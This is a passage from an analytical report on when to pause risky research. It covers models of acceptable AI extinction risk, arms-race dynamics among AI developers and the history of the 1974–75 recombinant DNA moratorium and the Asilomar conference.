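| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

People might accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or only a 2% chance, depending on γ, which nobody can measure precisely. But if the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year brings a loss of 12% and a gain of 10%, so they shouldn't use the AI at all, whatever γ is.

Longer life can justify more risk than extra consumption can, because its value doesn't diminish in the same way. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), Jones explains that if AI also halved death rates, the acceptable risk would rise from 4% to 25% or more. The claim that delay leads to more deaths is therefore a much better argument for continuing than the claim that it slows growth. Jones doesn't offer his results as predictions or recommendations, and he warns that the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than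 the average person.

His simple model also leaves out anything people might learn by waiting. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends his work to cover pauses. The original table of optimal pauses came from faulty code, and Houlden announced in August 2025 that, with corrected code, pauses did turn out to be worthwhile in some cases.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

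Bostrom makes longer life the centre of his argument, and he counts only the interests of people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Suppose that launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching then increases life expectancy if

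(1 - *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If life expectancy rose only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets safety work reduce the risk over time, while people go on dying of other causes. The best delay depends on how dangerous the system is at the start and how fast the work goes, as these results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show:

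| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

People gain too little by waiting if safety work is very slow, and they don't need to wait long if it is very fast. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and then probably pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. He worries that if a pause comes too early, people will decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped.

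Bostrom's results are sensitive to his assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, his formulas give a limit of about 44% instead of 97%. For a 50% risk that safety work can't reduce, the best choice changes from launching immediately to never launching. Better medicine would also reduce the harm from waiting. Bostrom says that if people became confident of slowing age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years.

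In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole approach. He complains that Bostrom leaves out future generations, even though many living people care about them. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life, though he cites no survey. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

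Bostrom said openly that he was setting future generations aside. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he wouldn't endorse this perspective as the whole truth and was working out what one part of a more complex view implies. Excluding future generations matters a great deal here, because he had argued in 2003 that if all possible future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile as long as it makes extinction less likely.

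Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, but Häggström points out that surgeons ask their patients first. This objection is harder to answer with a calculation. However, a long delay would also override some people's wishes, especially those of the old and the seriously ill, who have the least time to wait.

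## The case that a race defeats a pause by one party

Someone may take an early warning seriously, wish that everyone would pause, and still refuse to stop alone. The usual argument for refusing has four steps:

1. Other laboratories, companies or countries will continue the research.
2. They will reach the same result, perhaps a little later.
3. They will be less careful.
4. Whoever paused will by then have lost any influence over how safely they proceed.

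If all of this is true, a pause by one party delays the danger slightly and leaves the technology to less careful developers. Each step in the argument predicts what people will do, so evidence can support or weaken it, and it may hold for some technologies but not others. Some governments also have a reason to race against even a careful rival, because they would regard the rival's success itself as a disaster.

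### Evidence for each step

People can be badly wrong about whether their rivals are continuing the work. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

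A pause can also change what rivals do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose research might trigger a disaster that ends both their profits. When the danger is low compared with the profits from further progress, each firm continues whatever the other does. When the danger is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. In that case, the first to stop can expect its rival to follow if each sees immediately when the other stops, but both may race until disaster strikes if they find out slowly enough. The model treats stopping as permanent, so it is only a rough guide to pauses, but it suggests that a pause nobody else can observe will achieve little.

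A public warning may even speed rivals up. Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models an AI laboratory that publishes proof of a dangerous capability. A competitor believes the proof but also suspects that the laboratory has made progress, so it sometimes accelerates in response. Laboratories with the most valuable leads therefore keep quiet more often. However, if a laboratory gains nothing from a warning except that others take precautions, it will volunteer one only when doing so reduces the expected risk of an accident.

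People can measure how soon others reach the same result, at least in AI. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Because the leaders kept advancing during these periods, the figures don't measure how fast rivals would advance if the leader stopped and they had nobody to learn from.

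There is some experimental evidence that competition makes people careless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a game in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their chance of a setback at the end. The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% instead of 60%, but found no significant difference. In exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. The evidence that falling behind had the same effect was weaker. The setback hurt only the player who took the risks, whereas the warnings at issue here concern harm to everyone.

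Evidence from working scientists supports this. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the structures of proteins and deposit them in a public database that records objective measures of quality. The most promising structures attracted the most competition, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publishing first. Poor data are not dangerous in themselves, but scientists who hurry their measurements would probably also hurry their precautions.

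This evidence supports the race argument but also counts against it. If competition makes people careless, it will probably also make the party that considered pausing careless. The claim that others will be less careful holds only if that party stays more careful than its rivals throughout the race.

Rivals may also hold back for reasons of their own. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, when two countries are only moderately hostile or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. This is reassuring about weak rivals, but a long pause by the leader could let them catch up.

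Scientists who lose a race for credit can keep their influence, but a country that came second to a decisive weapon might have no say. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work, though the winners received more attention. Paul Berg halted his experiments in 1971 and lost his technical lead about two years later, yet in 1974 he helped lead the call for a wider pause. Herbert Boyer, one of the scientists who had overtaken him, signed it.

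### Why competitors cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the tension between speed and safety into a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, though the model could apply to any technology with a large prize for finishing first. It has four main variables:

- The number of teams, *n*.
- Each team's capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ* (mu). When *μ* is large, skill matters more than taking risks.
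- Each team's level of safety, *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- The teams' enmity, *e*. At 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest value of *c* - *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 - *e* to everyone else, and a disaster is worth 0 to all.

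Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss are equal:

*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

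Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when *μ* is 1, so that the largest possible difference in capability gives a team as much advantage as abandoning all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
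|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team rarely wins a crowded race. With *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

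Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that learns it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leader who sees a rival close behind. With two bitter rivals and *μ* at 2, the risk is zero if neither knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own and 42% if each knows both. When enmity and *μ* are both low, however, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than each team knowing only its own, as the first row of the table shows.

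The model explains why racing teams take risks, but it does little to support the claim that a careful team should stay in the race. If one of five bitter rivals who know nothing about capabilities dropped out, the risk of disaster would fall from 80% to 75%, and with only two such rivals it would fall from 50% to zero. The race argument assumes that the team considering a pause is more careful than the others, but in this model all the teams have the same attitude to safety and differ only in skill.

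Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues generalize the two-team version by adding luck. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead nearly guarantees victory, and they find that decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins.

They also find that making both countries' capabilities public has two opposite effects. The countries compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but sacrifice safety to win if they learn that they are close. The second effect is stronger only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise, making capabilities public is safer than having each country know only its own. This limits Armstrong and colleagues' earlier finding that secrecy is safer for bitter rivals.

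Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping the United States would give up. The Americans believed they were behind and rushed to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

A pause by the leader narrows the gap between the competitors. In a decisive race between hostile countries that can see each other's progress, the narrower gap could make both less careful once the leader resumes.

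### The worked example with a rival

A rival also changes how much waiting is worth. In the earlier example, the research had a benefit of 100 and a 2% chance of losing 3,000. Going ahead was worth 40, and waiting a year was worth 30 + 58*d*, where *d* is the chance that the year's study reveals a real danger if there is one.

Now suppose that a rival runs the same research during the pause with probability *q*. The study then comes too late to prevent anything, because the rival has already brought about both the benefit and the danger. Waiting is worth only 30 in that case, so on average it is worth

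30 + 58*d*(1 - *q*).

With *d* at 0.5, waiting is still better than going ahead if *q* is below about 0.66. If being overtaken means a further loss of 20, waiting is better only if *q* is below about 0.39.

| Chance that the study reveals a real danger | Highest *q* at which waiting is better | Highest *q* if being overtaken means a further loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
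| 1 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

A pause can therefore be worthwhile even when a rival is more likely than not to continue, if the study is informative and losing the lead does little harm. A pause is much harder to justify when the rival is careless. If the danger were 4% in the rival's hands instead of 2%, the limit for *d* = 0.5 would be about 0.21, even with no further loss from being overtaken.

These sums include no added danger from a second laboratory once one has done the research. That is reasonable if the danger comes from the discovery itself, such as a published method that anyone could misuse, but wrong if each laboratory has its own 2% chance of an accident. In that case, going ahead alongside a rival would have an expected loss of 120 and a net value of -20, so the average value of going ahead would be 40 - 60*q*. With *d* at 0.5, waiting would be better whatever the value of *q*, even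 if being overtaken meant a loss of 20. The common argument that "someone else will do it anyway" is therefore much stronger when the danger is misuse than when it is an accident.

### How long a leader can afford to stop

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is mainly about agreements between rival AI powers, but it begins with what happens if the leading country restrains itself alone. In the paper's model, the follower advances through both its own research and diffusion, the flow of knowledge from the leader to those behind. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month, so it is fast while the gap is wide and slows as the gap narrows. The follower therefore has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

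In Gan's main scenario, the follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, or learning from the leader. A follower that advanced at a steady speed without learning from the leader would catch up in six months.

These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the six months and the 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Nobody has measured the 81% share, which is the value that makes those two figures consistent. In a simpler version with steady speeds, the share would be 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. The result also depends on the follower having much less computing power than the leader. With equal computing power, a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months.

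A leader that slows down can keep its lead for longer than one that halts. In the main scenario, it can cut the share of its computing power used for capability research from 50% to just under 1% without being overtaken, although its lead will shrink.

Gan then asks how the leader's restraint affects the combined risk of catastrophe from both countries while the follower races. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months at full speed, and Gan assumes that the leader's own development at that speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The results depend heavily on whether the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes, for instance because that country can then defend everyone against the other's AI.

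| What the leader does | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if both run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months without safety research | 71% | 96% |
| Keeps the monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 97% |

The last two are rules for pacing, or deliberately slowing the rate at which the most capable models improve. They cut the leader's own risk from 75% to 65% and 68%. But they slow the leader late in the period, when its models are already very capable, and the follower can then catch up, which leaves the world with two dangerous programmes at once. If the first to finish ends the danger, the global risk is higher than in an unrestrained race.

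The 12-month pause works much better because it comes early and the leader spends it on safety research. But most of the benefit disappears if the follower's programme is still dangerous after the leader has finished. The comparison shows that a unilateral pause and a unilateral slowdown can have opposite effects, so evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the other, though the percentages are not forecasts.

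### When racing is irrational

The race argument takes for granted that winning is better than losing. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) replies that this may be false if the technology could destroy the winner. She compares three games between two players who each decide whether to build. Building uses up 1 unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. In a "suicide race", everyone loses 10 units if anybody builds. The third game has a 50% chance of each outcome. Her rules give a player these results:

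| Game | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | -10 | -1 |
| 50% chance of destruction | 0 | -1 | -10 | -6 |
| Certain destruction | 0 | -11 | -10 | -11 |

In the arms race, a selfish player should build no matter what the rival does. If destruction is certain, a selfish player should never build, even if the rival does. With a 50% chance of destruction, a selfish player should make the same choice as the rival, so two players who trust each other to hold back have no reason to race.

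With these payoffs, the arms race turns into the game of matching at a 45% chance of destruction, and building stops making sense at 90%. Grace made up the numbers, and extinction would surely be worse than a loss of 10. If it meant a loss of 1,000, building alone would make sense only while the chance of destruction was below about 0.9%. But a player who was sure the rival was building would still do better to build up to a 90% chance, because in this game a second builder adds no danger. A worse disaster therefore strengthens the case against starting a race much more than the case for leaving one.

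In Grace's more detailed model, a party already in a race can also influence the result through safety work. Each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and some of its safety work also protects the other side. In one example, half of each side's safety work helps the other, and AI built without adequate safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom. The rival puts everything into speed and would make somewhat worse use of a victory. A party that commits fully to safety lowers its chance of winning from 50% to zero, but this is still its best choice because it makes the rival's AI much safer. This counters the claim that whoever stops racing loses all influence, but only if the winner uses the loser's safety research.

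Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model firms that care only about profit. The danger depends on how far the most advanced firm has moved beyond what safety research can handle. When the danger is great enough, the leader does best to advance to a certain point and then pause until safety research or its rival catches up, even though that rival keeps racing. The leader can pause because the rival adds no danger until it takes the lead.

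In Time in 2023, Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Running could break the ice under them all, but one person is tempted to sprint because someone else might sprint less carefully. She added that most people hardly care which company wins, while researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a great deal. Those researchers and investors may therefore accept a risk that would be irrational for everyone else.

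Her argument can persuade only those who believe the warning. A rival who thinks the risk is small will see an ordinary race, and will think a more worried competitor who stops is giving up the prize.

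## Asilomar and the recombinant DNA moratorium

Beginning in 1974, molecular biologists put off the disputed recombinant DNA experiments for about seven months, although they were competing hard and some thought the danger was negligible. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. It ended at the Asilomar conference centre in California, and people who want scientists to deal with a new danger have called for "another Asilomar" ever since.

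### From a tumour virus to a public letter

The worry began with SV40, the monkey virus that Paul Berg had planned to put into *E. coli*. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), some batches of polio vaccine had contained the virus because manufacturers grew the vaccine in monkey kidney cells. In January 1973 about 100 scientists met at Asilomar to discuss tumour viruses in the laboratory. They found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in people. The several million people who had received contaminated vaccine also showed no unusual pattern of cancer, and some of the scientists left less worried.

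Five months later, in June 1973, scientists raised broader concerns at a conference on nucleic acids. Herbert Boyer described what he could do with EcoRI, an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, so that pieces from different organisms join easily. Someone in the audience remarked that they could now combine any DNA. Two researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the next morning the remaining attendees voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, reports that only a slim majority wanted to publish the request. The request appeared in *Science* that September.

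The academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. He later told Discover that they didn't know whether there was any danger, and that writing to their friends seemed "the only honest thing to do". David Baltimore and Richard Roblin were ready to urge a halt to a wide range of experiments, while others felt that any moratorium infringed on scientists' freedom to design their own work. The group settled on a short list of experiments to halt, partly because they thought other scientists were more likely to accept a short one.

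In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the letter that came out of this meeting, they asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

- Making new plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another) that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have.
- Linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

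They asked only that scientists think carefully before joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, although they pointed out that many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

Some scientists gave up work they were already doing. Baltimore put aside studies of polio that used the new technique. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist in Alabama, stopped his own plasmid experiments and sent the signatories a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions on some points. He also sent hundreds of copies to colleagues. In Britain, the Medical Research Council effectively banned the experiments on the list. British officials had a recent reason for caution, since smallpox had escaped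 from a London laboratory in March 1973 and killed two people.

The letter had a mixed reception. *Nature* accidentally left some words out of its version, which made the letter seem to cover naturally occurring plasmids. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson, who had worked on such plasmids for years, complained about the announcement's pompous tone and never came to accept it.

### How graded containment replaced the pause

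The international meeting took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, including 83 from American institutions, 51 from other countries and 21 from the news media.

The participants had very little data. The problem was clearest for the working group on DNA from animals and plants, because the experiments it considered most suspect were also the ones that would show whether the suspicion was justified. The group on plasmids proposed six classes of experiment and said that nobody should do those in the sixth at all for the time being. The group on animal viruses thought that the existing rules for tumour viruses were mostly adequate.

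Two ideas resolved this difficulty. The first, which Berg later credited, was to require stricter safeguards for riskier experiments, so the scientists no longer had to choose between continuing the moratorium and abandoning it. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, promoted the second, biological containment. Scientists would breed bacteria, plasmids and viruses that couldn't survive outside the laboratory, so any that got past the air locks and filters would die. Some participants were so taken with this idea that they worked late into the night and had a design for a safer virus on paper by morning.

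Berg, Baltimore and colleagues set out four levels of containment in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975). The examples below are simplified.

| Level | Typical experiment | Physical precautions | Biological precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | None |
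| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, limited access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Safer organisms as they become available |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, air pressure kept below that outside | Organisms much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
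| High | Work that could create a severe danger to staff or the public | Air locks, showers, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested organisms whose growth scientists can confine to the laboratory |

Three kinds of experiment stayed off limits: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of any culture that could make a harmful product. Toxin genes had also been on the 1974 list. Most of the tumour-virus work moved from the deferred list to moderate containment, but scientists could do it only in weakened organisms, which were still under development in February 1975. High-containment laboratories were also scarce and expensive. So for some researchers the pause continued in practice, but they could now work towards a technical condition for ending it.

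The organizers intended the scheme to be provisional. They expected estimates of risk to be "difficult and intuitive at first" and wanted the strictest precautions at the beginning, with changes as knowledge improved. They also asked for research on whether laboratory bacteria survive in the wild, and noted that molecular biologists did not usually do this kind of work and would need help from people who did.

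### The dissenters

Both opponents and supporters of strict controls objected to the proposals. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the moratorium lifted without the kind of restrictions the plasmid group proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organizers, immediately asked him what had changed in six months. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, feared that the recommendations would harden into law. By contrast, the virologist Andrew Lewis refused to sign his group's first report because he wanted no work with animal viruses until scientists had safer organisms to put the DNA into. The next day, the group agreed to require biological containment.

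The organizers wanted to avoid votes, but Brenner forced one on whether work should resume with safeguards, and nearly everyone agreed that it should. In the last minutes of the meeting, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement, which he and the other organizers had drafted overnight. Fredrickson reports four or five votes against it. Watson, Lederberg and Stanley Cohen were among those opposed, and Cohen protested that he couldn't support wording he had not seen.

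*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, reports a more serious complaint. Based on what Cohen and Boyer told him, the author Henry Bourne suggested that the atmosphere was so unpleasant that some scientists were afraid to vote as they believed. Cohen and Boyer had reason to resent restrictions on a technique they had invented, and it is hard to know how many others felt the same. At the least, a hurried show of hands just before lunch is weak evidence that nearly everyone agreed on the details.

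### From recommendations to federal rules

The day after the conference, a new NIH committee adopted the organizers' statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Turning it into permanent guidelines took another 16 months. That summer, the committee produced a draft that many scientists thought was weaker than what they had agreed to at Asilomar. Berg objected, and 48 biologists signed a joint protest. The committee tightened the draft in December, and NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976.

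The guidelines gave each type of experiment a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3. EK referred to *E. coli* K-12, the strain that most laboratories used. According to the National Library of Medicine, EK1 meant the ordinary strain, which is unlikely to colonize the human bowel. EK2 meant a weakened version, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, scientists also had to confirm the low survival rate by feeding the bacteria to animals.

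A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria. At the EK2 standard, about 10 would survive a spill of that size, compared with about 100,000 in a 10-litre spill. Biological containment therefore made small accidents much less worrying, but not large ones. This helps explain why the organizers had treated volume as a danger in itself.

The scientists had hoped to settle the matter among themselves, but they failed. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes how the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own three-month moratorium in 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory. A review board that included a nun, an engineer and a community activist heard more than 100 hours of testimony. It then recommended letting the work proceed under rules close to NIH's. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research.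 None passed, partly because Berg and other scientists lobbied against them.

NIH did not substantially relax its restrictions until the end of 1978, nearly four years after Asilomar. By then scientists had held several more safety workshops, including one in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, where they concluded that E. coli K-12 was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen. NIH then moved many experiments to lower categories, and by 1995 most recombinant DNA work in the United States was unregulated.

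### A false alarm?

The hazards that prompted the letter never appeared. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reported no documented harm to public health from the technology after 20 years and millions of experiments. *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) put the number of experiments at hundreds of millions. Biologists had also learned that genes move between species in nature, which made laboratory transfers seem less alien.

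Strict containment can't be the main explanation for this record, because most of the experiments were done after the rules were loosened, and good high schools now teach the technique. The weakened bacteria also turned out to be hardier than their designers had believed. In this report's terms, the warning was a false alarm, at least about accidents, which were the signatories' concern.

They may still have been right to issue it. Grace points out that someone can think a danger unlikely and still want to prepare for it. She also found that scientists still disagreed about whether their predecessors should have known better in 1975.

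Scientists learned little about the danger during the seven-month pause, apart from some British evidence that K-12 seldom passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. The case therefore gives rather poor support to the usual argument for waiting, which is that it allows time to learn about the risk. Most of the reassuring evidence came later, from experiments done under containment and from studies of the bacteria themselves. The pause was useful mainly because it gave scientists time to devise and agree on precautions. A pause can therefore be worthwhile even when people learn almost nothing about the risk, as long as they use the time to make the work safer.

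Watson came to regard the moratorium as a mistake. He called it "a silly emotional response" that should make scientists ashamed, and called himself a "jackass" for signing the letter. Berg was more guarded. When a television interviewer asked him in 1977 whether he had regrets, he said the moratorium had been right at the time, but he didn't know what he would do if he were deciding again. He later told a senator that the political aftermath had become "nightmarish and disastrous". By 2004 he was much happier with the outcome, and argued that scientists had earned the public's trust by raising the problem before anyone else could raise it against them.

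Berg's argument has some merit, since Congress never passed a restrictive law. But the warning that earned the scientists credit also started a quarrel with the public. Fredrickson, who directed NIH from 1975 and had to deal with the consequences, describes about five years of recriminations between the two sides.

### Why the pause held

Nobody enforced the pause in the United States, so the claim that everyone observed it rests largely on the absence of any known violation. But the field was small and researchers talked to each other, so they would probably have noticed a published result from a forbidden experiment.

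Few laboratories worked with recombinant DNA, and they shared suppliers. The field's leaders knew one another and trained one another's students. Newcomers often had to telephone Berg for materials, and he asked what they planned to do with them. One company that sold the cutting enzymes enclosed a notice with a shipment, stating that it supplied them on the understanding that nobody would use them for the deferred experiments.

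The leading researchers stopped first. Cohen and Boyer, who had the best technique in the world, signed the letter calling for the moratorium. Scientists who complied therefore did not fall further behind the leaders, as they would have if only the lagging labs had called for a halt.

NIH funded the vast majority of American recombinant DNA projects and could refuse money to anyone who ignored its rules. This power did more to enforce the guidelines than the pause, which scientists observed before NIH had any rules on the subject. In Britain, the funder's decision influenced the pause from the start.

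The moratorium was short and well defined. The signatories named particular experiments and promised a meeting within months. Biologists could continue most of their other work, and those who disagreed with the pause could expect a chance to argue against it soon. Their patience probably would not have lasted much longer. While NIH was still drafting its guidelines, Fredrickson heard a warning that scientists were "close to mutiny".

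The scientists at Asilomar faced little commercial pressure. A few companies, including Merck and General Electric, sent researchers, but nobody had a product to sell. Berg believes that people later lost interest in banning the research because of the prospect of commercial products. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that such a voluntary agreement would be harder to reach today, because competition is fiercer and the field is larger. Companies followed the NIH guidelines, although nothing obliged them to. They could afford good containment, and the government eventually made compliance a condition for approving their products.

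The scientists at Asilomar faced little visible military pressure. The United States and the Soviet Union had been making progress on banning biological weapons, and Soviet scientists attended the conference. One of them told the closing session that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. The Soviet government was running a secret biological weapons programme, but the other participants did not know this and so had no reason to fear falling behind it.

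On the last evening, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained to the scientists how courts might hold them liable for an accident and how the Department of Labor might regulate their laboratories. By most accounts this frightened them more than the biological risks did, and they went into the final session determined to agree on something.

All these conditions were present at once, so we can't tell from a single case which were necessary. My guess is the field's small size and the participation of its leaders.

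### The critics' case

Berg and his fellow organizers reported inviting session chairs and people those chairs chose, scientists doing or planning recombinant DNA work, and experts on its hazards. Most participants therefore stood to gain if the research resumed. Grace found that this affected how they saw the danger. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Robert Pollack, whose telephone call had started the affair, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake.

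Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the conference an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. The organizers had invited Jonathan Beckwith, a member of the group, but when he couldn't attend, they turned down the younger colleague he suggested. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who spoke at the meeting, told the scientists that weighing the risks of their experiments against the benefits was "a social decision".

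The organizers kept biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda. Berg and Singer later said this was deliberate, because time was short and such uses seemed speculative. One working group still warned about military uses in its report and recommended a treaty to ban them.

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, collect later scholars' objections. The main one is that when the developers of a technology decide which dangers count, the public and its regulators can only react to the developers' agenda.

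Berg replies that the narrow agenda made agreement possible. The participants disagreed about how likely an accident was, but they all wanted to avoid one and wanted the science to continue, so they could bargain. He doubts that a similar meeting could settle disputes over embryo research or genetically modified food, where people disagree about what is right and many have money at stake.

He is probably right about the agreement. A meeting that had to resolve the ethics of human genetic engineering in four days would have resolved nothing. But this is a reason to discuss the wider questions separately, and the organizers could have asked for that without endangering their own meeting. It also doesn't explain why they included so few experts in public health or ecology, who could have helped with the narrow question.

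### Two anniversaries

In 2000 Capron brought many of the original participants back to Asilomar, along with historians, ethicists and officials. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* reproduces part of his later account. Those attending agreed that the 1975 meeting had succeeded only because the organizers confined it to safety. According to Blue and Hogan, they also thought the model was no longer suitable, because opinion on biotechnology had polarized and commercial interests had given scientists conflicts of interest.

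About 300 people attended the fiftieth-anniversary meeting in February 2025, including young researchers the organizers had invited from around the world. The scientists who spoke to Michigan Public wanted to keep discussing dangers early but did not expect to repeat the original conference. Kate Adamala, who had joined the call for a moratorium on mirror life, thought researchers still had to meet about the risks they could foresee. Michael Imperiale had come to believe that people other than researchers should also have a say. John Marken of the California Institute of Technology noted that scientists now want to design microbes that live outdoors, for instance in concrete, where they would repair cracks. Containment, the solution adopted in 1975, does not work for organisms meant to be released.

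### Asilomar as a model for AI

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference at Asilomar on AI and published 23 principles for developing it. Blue and Hogan see this as a conscious imitation of the biologists' conference, but with the order reversed. The biologists wrote their rules during a pause in their research, whereas the institute published its principles first and called for a pause only in 2023.

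The precedent supports some modest claims about AI. Experts can take an unproven danger seriously, agree to stop particular work for some months, and use the time to write rules that they later relax. Grace also found that informal pressure among colleagues can achieve a good deal without a law.

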